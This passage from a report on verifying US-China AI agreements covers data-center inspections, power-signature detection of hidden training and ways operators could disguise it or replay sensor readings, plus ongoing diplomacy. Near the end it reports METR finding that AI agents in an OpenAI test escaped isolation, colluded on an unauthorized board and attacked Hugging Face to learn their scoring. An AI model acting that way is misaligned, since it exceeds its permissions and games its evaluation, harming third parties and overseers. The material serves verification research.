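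This is convincing for a company's most valuable secrets. Nobody can read a model's weights or the code that trains it by looking at a rack. But a rival might care about several things that inspectors could see:

- **Networking.** The way cables and switches connect the racks indicates how many chips can work on one job. It may also reveal engineering choices that took the company years to get right.
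- **Spare capacity.** Empty racks with power and cooling already in place show how quickly a site could grow. Racks that are switched off might show that the host has trouble getting parts or electricity.
- **Security.** Locks, guard posts and blind spots between cameras would interest a saboteur, or a thief who wanted the weights.

Inspectors who came four times a year would gradually build up a detailed picture, and doors and guard posts change less often than hardware.

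Harack and colleagues' argument also stops applying once a visitor brings in a device. A phone can record images and sound, a hidden receiver might pick up signals from the equipment, and a USB stick in the wrong port could open the network to an attack. The host also has to worry about devices visitors leave behind. Inspectors should therefore enter without their own electronics, which leaves open what they will use to read the chips.

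### Hiding one thing while showing another

The rules of managed access, which come from the chemical weapons treaty, would have to settle what a host may cover. At a data center they might look like this:

| Item | What inspectors need to know | How the host could protect the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Serial numbers, and whether the chips work | Cover neighboring racks, or bring the chosen server to a bench |
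| Network equipment | Whether undeclared cables leave the hall | Cover labels and switches, but show every cable that passes through a wall |
| Screens and job lists | Nothing, during a chip count | Turn them off |
| Empty racks | That they contain no chips | Open only a random few |
| Locks and guard posts | That nobody can remove chips unseen | Use a fixed route and escorts, and show only the exits |
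| Military computing | That its chips are within the agreed exemption | Put it in a separate building |

Some of these protections weaken the inspection. A fixed route keeps visitors away from guard posts, but it lets the host know which racks the inspectors will never see. The inspectors should therefore be able to choose any rack, even if the host chooses the route. If a technician brings the server to a bench, an inspector has to watch it the whole way, or the host could swap it. The host can cover labels but should not cover a whole row, because a row of 20 racks can hold 1,440 chips.

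The host could supply the inspectors' scanners and cameras to protect itself from hidden recorders. The inspectors might then worry that a scanner was rigged to display the expected serial number whatever it scanned. To address this, the host could bring ten identical scanners and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. Altering even one scanner would put the host at risk of being caught, and altering all ten would make detection certain if the inspectors' engineers were good enough.

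Military computing is much easier to exempt in a separate building than in one hall of a shared building. If a separate building is impossible, the exempt hall should have its own power meter and locked entrance, with no fast network links to the halls that inspectors can visit. The inspectors could then at least tell how large the exempt hall was and whether it was growing.

A host might also ask for inspectors from a neutral body, but Baker and colleagues warn that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence available to a major power. As a compromise, they suggest that a national inspection office hire citizens of other countries, at least for interviews.

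### Inspections on demand

A challenge inspection of an undeclared building would be easier in one respect than an inspection of a declared data center. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing, because a large group of undeclared AI chips would itself be a violation.

The 24 hours' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also matter less. A host could stop a computing job and erase it in that time, but removing a secret cluster of 5,000 H100s would mean disconnecting 625 heavy servers and driving them away where satellites might see them. Even then, the building would still have about 6 megawatts of power supply and cooling, which no ordinary warehouse needs. Inspectors could also question the staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors this right, and proposes international teams for searches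 because local officials might warn the suspects.

Knowing where to go is harder, so Baker and colleagues count these inspections only as a supplement to other checks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of catching a training run divided among many sites, since evidence found at one site can expose the others. But some training methods can continue after losing a site, so inspectors would have to coordinate visits to several sites. Searching all the sites in the 20-site scheme described earlier at the same time would use up the year's quota of 20 inspections.

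Harack and colleagues warn that a state might demand access for reasons unrelated to the agreement. It could name an intelligence agency's headquarters as a suspected data center, or interrupt a competitor's work just before a product launch. It could also issue a challenge just to watch by satellite what the host hurried to move.

A quota limits how often this can happen, but it doesn't protect a sensitive building from a single visit. A better safeguard might be for inspectors to check the building's power supply first. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.3 megawatts for its servers alone. If the building's grid connection and generators could supply only a small fraction of that, the inspectors could leave without entering. A headquarters with its own large computer rooms would fail this test, and its owner would have to let the inspectors in or accept that its rival would assume the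 building hid a cluster.

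## Experiments on checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find all 100,000 declared chips in their racks still don't know whether the chips spent the past month answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Workload checks are meant to determine this, which makes them the first stage of inspection to deal directly with AI development. The most informative experiments date from 2026 and used either one to eight chips at a time or a computer simulation. Their results are good for honest operators but mixed when the operator is trying to hide something.

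### How much chip time needs explaining

Compute accounting sets the standard that the methods have to meet. Suppose the operator explains what 80,000 of the chips did over 30 days and leaves 20,000 unexplained. If each of the 20,000 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as an H100 does at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, together they could perform

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

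This is about the size of the training run for GPT-4. The whole site could perform about 10²⁶ operations in that time, so inspectors who wanted to rule out a hidden run of this size would have to account for more than 80 percent of the chip time. A smaller run or a longer period makes their job much harder:

| Hidden run to rule out | Share to account for over 30 days | Share to account for over a year |
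|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 81 percent | 98.4 percent |
| 10²⁵ operations | 90 percent | 99.2 percent |
| 10²⁴ operations | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |

The yearly figures matter more, because an operator can save a half-trained model at the end of one month and resume training it the next. If a tenth of the chip time went unexplained every month, the unexplained computing would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of the year.

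Small errors in honest-looking accounts can also leave room for a violation. Suppose inspectors assume that the declared jobs ran at 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, but the operator's engineers reached 44 percent. The jobs would finish early and free 9 percent of the site's computing capacity, enough for almost 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Predicting how efficiently a given job can run is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

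### Telling training from inference by power use

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power draw for five seconds at a time. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The dip probably occurs because the chip is waiting for its memory.

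Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used the built-in sensors in Nvidia's chips, which measure things such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained their detector to catch the disguised training.

Both detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the operator's declared work on an H200 and then flagged anything that looked different. This detector needs no examples of cheating, so it doesn't depend on guessing how an operator will disguise it.

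A meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down. Their detector therefore divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. When the drift was small, it detected every simulated run, while a search for a single fixed rhythm detected 59 percent.

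| Study | Equipment | Operator not hiding anything | Operator disguising training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to eight chips at a time; built-in sensors, one reading a second | 98.2 percent accuracy | 95.2 percent average accuracy on new disguises; 43 to 87 percent on the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; outside probe, 10 million readings a second | 97 percent accuracy | At least 99 percent detection for three disguises; 48 to 88 percent for a fourth, or at least 98 percent with an added rule |
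| Kimpson | One H200; outside probe, 200,000 readings a second | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Detection of at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center; one meter, 20 readings a second | At least 96 percent detection in five minutes, with 1 percent false alarms | As little as 27 percent detection in five minutes, but at least 87 percent over a day |

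The evasion tested in the last column is weaker than what a determined state could attempt. The researchers devised the disguises themselves, and Kimpson did not adapt them to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari went further by letting the evader study earlier detectors, which lowered the average accuracy on new disguises to 92.2 percent. But they had to assume that nobody had tampered with the readings. An operator controls the software that reports the readings, so a government could replay those from a day of innocent use. An outside probe avoids this problem, provided the inspecting state owns it and can stop the host from interfering with it.

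The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small trials, the only one that defeated the simulated meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model. A government might well accept that, but the extra computation makes the run harder to hide in the accounts. With this disguise, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take up 19 to 35 percent of the example site's month instead of 10 percent.

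False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. Rahman and Tajdari's detector mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, so 100,000 chips each running one non-training job would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Kimpson had a single false alarm, but at that rate 100,000 probes would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that behave alike at the same time. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6 percent of the training that used several chips, which is somewhat encouraging, but none of that training used more than eight.

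An alarm from Kimpson's detector also means only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare. It went off almost continuously during harmless work unrelated to AI. If the original recordings left out a kind of declared work, constant alarms usually revealed the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recordings, the detector could later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. These also need to cover several days, because a short recording from one day made 29 percent of the same work look suspicious on other days. Inspectors should then test the alarm by running disguised training of their own, since a faulty detector may still catch training that nobody has tried to hide.

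The simulated meter has different weaknesses. Other machines with a similar rhythm can set it off. The simulation also did not include batteries large enough to smooth out a building's power use, or training methods without the regular pauses. The method still worked when training used as little as 20 percent of the site's computing power, the same share as the 20,000 unexplained chips. Evidence from real buildings comes only from cooperative operators. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a study of cloud data centers in which training servers peaked together and left about 3 percent of power capacity unused, compared with 21 percent for inference.

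The inspecting state can learn from a power meter whether a large training run is probably under way, but not what the model is for or what data went into it. The rhythm of the power draw depends on the size of the model, the number of examples in each step and the network between the chips, so months of readings would provide clues to all three. They would also show when each run began, stopped or crashed. Daley warns that compliance data of this kind can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Probes on single chips carry more risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model divides its work among its parts.

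### Counting operations by their energy

Recognizing training doesn't show how much of it took place. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity bill should limit the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on Nvidia's older A100 chips. The trouble is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. The most it can hide within the energy budget is

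(D × (h − l) + u) / c

Here D is the number of declared operations, h and l are the highest and lowest energy each might have used, u is the uncertainty about other power use such as cooling, and c is the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. The time left on the chip sets a second limit.

In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of what the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule that matched the expected energy exactly hid at least 41 percent. Under the strictest conditions, including the right to repeat the declared work and observe how the chip was running, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

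If H100s behaved the same way, even 5.9 percent would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at the example site. That is slightly less than the GPT-4-sized run, but the total over two months would be larger. Not all of those operations would be useful for training, so the real danger is smaller. Still, a power meter seems much better at detecting the kind of work than at measuring the amount. The inspecting state can also learn from the readings how busy the site is, which may reveal weak demand for a company's products or a sudden military need for computing.

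The calculation assumes that the declared work really took place. A meter can't confirm that, so someone has to repeat some of it.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A checker can repeat inference by giving the same model the same question and comparing the answers. The answers can differ slightly because computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order in which they add them. An operator could blame any mismatch on rounding, or use the small differences to hide messages or extra computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives results identical to the last bit if the checker knows certain details of how the original ran. The host would have to record these details with each answer, and rounding could then no longer explain a mismatch.

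An exact match shows that the declared model produced the declared answer, but not that the chips did nothing else. A match would help inspectors check a claim that a particular model passed a safety test, because they could confirm that the model serving customers is the one that took the test.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If 300 pieces of declared work, chosen at random in proportion to chip time, all match, inspectors can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the records are false. But 1 percent of the example site's yearly capacity is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still enough for a violation. With 3,000 matching samples, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. Inspectors also need the accounts, because work that the host never recorded can't appear in the sample.

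Training is harder to repeat. The inspectors need the model's weights at some saved point, the exact data used after that point and a lot of computing power. One minute of training on 100,000 chips would take 128 similar chips 13 hours to repeat, and the smaller cluster would probably add the numbers in a different order, which makes an exact match difficult. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could design code or data to pass a partial repetition while concealing something else. They count tests that catch such designs among the unsolved problems.

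Mathematical proofs could replace some of this repetition. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove in milliseconds, rather than minutes, that a given model produced a given answer. The method relies on the fact that models with sufficiently different answers must also differ in their internal calculations. However, the proofs reveal some information about the model and cover only inference.

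### Recording traffic and trusting the computer that checks it

A host could also invent a tidy set of records and offer those for sampling. To prevent this, network taps would copy the data as it moves between chips, or in and out of a cluster. The copies would contain business secrets and customers' messages, so the inspecting state shouldn't receive them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything crossing a cluster's boundary as short codes with a time attached, like the codes that seal a list of sites. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) builds a full procedure around such taps:

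1. The taps copy the traffic, and the inspecting state receives only a signed code for each piece.
2. The host stores the traffic itself for an agreed period.
3. The inspecting state later picks some of the codes at random.
4. The host puts the matching traffic into a sealed computer system, along with whatever the system needs to repeat the work.
5. The system releases a short result in a format that both states have approved.

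Both papers present designs rather than tests of working equipment. The designs would fill a gap left by gate guards, who can't see a finished model leave over a cable. A tap would record a transfer that large, and the host would have to explain it. The timing and volume of the codes could still reveal how many customers a service has, or when a company deploys a new model.

Traffic inside a cluster is more informative and harder to check. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody can yet use all the data that a cluster's chips exchange to verify that the cluster did only the declared work. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that workshop participants identified a possible conflict between such checks and the strictest security standards, which involve encrypted network traffic, and discussed ways around it.

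The sealed computer system is the most delicate part, because the host's best model may have to go into it. Baker and colleagues call for small "trusted clusters" that both states can physically guard. Scher and Thiergart think such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Each state has to believe that the cluster will neither leak its secrets nor report a false result, and either might suspect the other of hiding something in the chips.

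*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that is meant to work without a chip that both sides trust. Several different sets of chips would repeat the same work, and the states would compare the results. A chip that one side had rigged to approve everything would then disagree with the others. The system would also have no outside network connection, and its operators would wipe the memory after each job. The design protects the result better than it protects the host's secrets, since every additional set of chips handles the host's data. The host would have to examine everything that leaves the room, including the hardware.

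If it works, the inspecting state learns only whether the sampled work matched its description and followed the rules. Everything else about the host's work stays secret, including any jobs that weren't sampled.

The states would also need a plan for mismatches. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a cheater can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, while an inspecting state that treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must conclude whether the cause was error or intent.

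### Links too slow for training

States could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out. The slow links would carry text to and from customers but not the weight changes that groups exchange during training.

Suppose each group can send and receive one megabyte a second. That is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens a second, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. To train a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the groups would have to exchange about two terabytes of changes. Sending those changes once would take 23 days, whereas an ordinary training run exchanges them about once a second.

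A group could still train a smaller model by itself. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Enforcing that limit would require smaller groups.

Better training methods are the main threat to this approach. If a developer could compress the exchanges a thousandfold, each would take about 33 minutes, and a method that needed only a few exchanges a day could work. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because a slow link can carry a model's attempts at a task to a training site elsewhere. Sending updated weights back to the groups would take much longer, however. The limit would therefore need regular revision. It would also interfere with services that produce video, which requires far more data than text.

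Inspectors would learn little from checking a bandwidth limit. They would examine and seal the cables and switches, which would show them the network layout and confirm that the groups of chips can't easily work together, but they would learn nothing about what each group computes. The more important drawback for the host is that it could no longer use the site for its own large training runs, even lawful ones. A bandwidth limit therefore suits sites that a host has declared for inference only.

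### Three technical layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in a framework of six largely independent layers. Three rely on equipment and three on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Layer | What it would do | What exists | Main unsolved problems |
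|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Keep trustworthy records of the chips' work | Proof of a chip's identity and of some of the code it runs | Checking that a finished chip matches its design, resisting tampering, replacing insecure chips |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Designs and a pilot on one rack | Interpreting the traffic, making suitable taps, building trusted clusters |
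| Outside sensors | Check that the declared work adds up to the expected total | Tests on single chips and simulations | Predicting a job's power use, catching work designed to fool a partial repetition, protecting the sensors |

Chip features are the most mature in ordinary business use. The FAR.AI talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can already prove to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, which is called attestation. A related feature, confidential computing, creates a protected area inside the chip and can prove which code is running there. The host could keep its data and weights hidden while the inspecting state checked the code against an approved version. But frequent changes to the code would again reveal how fast the laboratory was working.

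Companies use these features to protect themselves from hackers and cloud providers. A rival state would have to guard against the government that hosts the chips, which may have years to take them apart and may have influence over their manufacturer. Beijing would have to trust a proof from an American chip, and Washington would have to trust one from a Huawei chip. Proof of what ran in the protected area also doesn't show what the chip did the rest of the time. Kimpson and colleagues say the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to show this doesn't exist yet.

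In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could evade all three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. They argue that each layer, once complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat several. If three layers each independently missed a violation 20 percent of the time, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But taps and sensors are not fully independent, because both need trusted clusters to analyze their data, and a flaw in the clusters could disable both layers.

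Since then, a few organizations have begun building equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot for repeating declared work, which uses network taps on a rack of H200s. Amodo also works on power analysis, memory wiping and tap design. It hosted the H200s that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used, so their results still need to be repeated on equipment from another source. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss attestation, repetition, sensors and related methods.

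Lucid Computing, a startup, is preparing a harder test. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and will publish its findings even if they are negative. This comes closer to the conditions of a treaty than an experiment in which the same researchers design both the detector and the disguise. But the red team has only the time and money of a research project, and a state could spend much more.

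### Measuring what leaks

The power experiments measured how well a monitor detects training, but not what else a rival could learn from the monitor's readings. The study that Daley cites measured and reduced information leaks of this kind, but only in six narrowly defined verification tasks.

Researchers could test a power meter in a similar way. They could give a second team the meter's readings and ask them to work out the size of the model, how often the laboratory started new experiments and how many of them failed. They could then reduce the number of readings per second until the team did no better than guessing, and check whether the monitor could still detect training. Detection seems to work with far fewer readings. The accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, and in a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues,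 a meter for a whole building needed only two readings a second.

Even a slow meter would show when a large training run started and stopped, because inspectors installed it to detect such runs. The host may be able to keep its model designs and the contents of its customers' messages secret, but a rival that can verify a limit on large training runs will also know roughly how many the host attempts.

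## What governments and companies have allowed so far

The United States and China have not yet had to decide whether to reveal that much. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they had announced would let either government inspect the other's data centers or require either to list its own. Evaluators and officials have looked much more closely at AI companies in their own countries.

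### Three summits in 2026

The two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the lapse to a mismatch in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, by contrast, describes generalists on both sides.

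Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue without describing its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

In September Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The Americans also kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has wanted to reopen that issue more consistently than any other.

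After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and said the dialogue would meet again by November. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account was that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (summarized in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*). Both governments have therefore confirmed the dialogue, but most of what is publicly known about the channel comes from Washington.

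The account of the two presidents' agreement on AI at the November summit in Shenzhen also comes from the American side. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

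All of this comes before the first of the five stages. A government might learn through an incident channel that its rival has lost control of a model, but not how many chips the rival has or where they are. The promise about military decisions would be hard to check even with full access to a data center, because inspectors could know exactly what software was running and still not know whether an officer had approved a strike.

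Leaving export controls out of the talks may also make the first stage harder to reach. China has more to reveal in an exchange of site lists, and access to better chips is an obvious request in return. Instead, the Commerce Department tightened the controls the week of the Shenzhen summit.

### Who gets in at home

American officials check some chips after they leave the country. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared their dummy servers for a Commerce Department visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* divides such checks into three kinds, which establish whether the chips are in an authorized place, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The Commerce Department, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out these checks. Checking the location is close to an inventory inspection, and checking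 the use is a kind of workload check.

A buyer puts up with these checks because it wants the chips. That leverage is weak with China. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a license, because China was building up its own supply.

Government evaluators have had access to models rather than buildings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their advanced models. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has also tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

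These arrangements are voluntary and politically fragile. According to Asia Society, the White House removed a new head of CAISI after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the center in June to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. If a government's own evaluators can be removed or restricted this easily, a foreign team would need its rights in writing.

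METR, an independent evaluator, has investigated what models did inside a company. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

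An outsider could learn this only from records of what the agents wrote and did. A power meter would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the chips were running models in a test, as OpenAI would have declared. If an agreement covers how models behave as well as the size of training runs, inspectors will need to read some of the models' work, which is what a host most wants to keep private.

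METR's second case was *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that the public version omits, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

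A rival government that had only the public documents would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. It might also have taken the omissions as a sign of something worse. A declaration about safety practices, like a list of chips, is unreliable unless someone checks it.

Some American states now require more than voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Illinois will go further from 2028, when its law will require annual independent audits of large AI developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could also train people whom an international inspectorate might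 later hire.

China also regulates its own AI companies. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes compulsory registration and testing of models, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government.

| Practice | Nearest stage | Why the host accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks and incident channel | Before declarations | Neither side has to open anything |
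| Disclosures under California's law | Declarations | The law requires them |
| Checks on exported chips | Inventory inspections, and some workload checks | The buyer wants the chips |
| Government tests of models | Workload checks, but of a model and not a site | The company volunteers, and the tester is its own government |
| METR's two examinations | Workload checks, using records | The evaluator doesn't work for a rival state |
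| Illinois audits from 2028 | Declarations with an outside check | The law will require them |

Only the first reason in the last column would apply to a team from a rival state. A company that gives METR access risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. If it let in Chinese officials, it would risk losing its secrets to a competitor's government, and Washington would probably forbid the visit.

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable, but as of July only approved American users could use Mythos. Using a model is not the same as inspecting a data center,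 however, and Mythos could help an attacker in ways that a chip count could not.

Domestic access shows that outsiders can examine an AI company without stopping its work, and that they find things the company's public documents don't contain. This is useful for designing inspections, but it is little evidence of whether a rival would be let in.

### What the parties say they would accept

Many people at the AI companies want governments to prepare for an international agreement. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that over 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research means AI systems developing better AI. But the signatories don't own the data centers and can't promise anyone access to them.

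Amodei can promise more, at least for one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside AI laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

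The waiting period would be particularly hard for a rival to verify. Power readings would look the same whether a model was helping the company's own researchers or answering customers' questions. Resident evaluators could check compliance fairly easily by reading records and talking to staff, but a foreign government would then have to trust evaluators it hadn't chosen.

Not all of Trump's advisers are convinced that even domestic rules are needed. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent is more willing to talk, and said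 before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. But he also thinks the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, and a government that believes this has reason to withhold information from its rival.

Chinese officials have so far spoken in general terms. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". In July, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

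Chinese scholars have been more specific, though they don't speak for the government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that several of them gave around the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. Xiao prefers narrow subjects such as technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents, partly because one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, with more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk.

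Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to saying what kind of inspection China would refuse. Cai supports reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and model-testing methods. But Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security matters.

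An inspection plan drafted in Washington and presented to Beijing would fail Cai's first test, even if its quotas were fully reciprocal. The second objection is harder to address because most large AI data centers are commercial, so almost any inspection would mean treating a civilian cloud service as a security matter. An agreement could limit the problem by covering only sites above a certain size. These scholars don't ask for foreign inspectors in data centers, but they don't rule them out if the terms are equal.

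Even a willing government might not know whom to send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who can evaluate an advanced model usually lack the power to make decisions, and the agencies with that power lack the skill. For example, CAISI can test a model but can't stop its release, and Beijing has no evaluator with a clear mandate.

### Three approaches from authors in both countries

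On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), the most direct attempt so far to find common ground on inspection. The paper examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. In March, the forum had brought scholars together at Fudan to compare the two countries' domestic rules, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

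Shih and colleagues begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Both governments could sign a statement that "advanced AI should be safe" without changing anything, but "the model now serving customers passed the agreed test" is specific enough to turn out false. Amodo says its tools might support a similar claim, as well as the claim that training is following agreed code and data.

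They then discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they see as complementary. The table shows how the three might apply to the claim about a tested model, using methods that exist or are in development.

| Approach | A possible check | What the rival state has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Auditors or officials watch the test, read the records and question staff | The people, and whoever appointed them |
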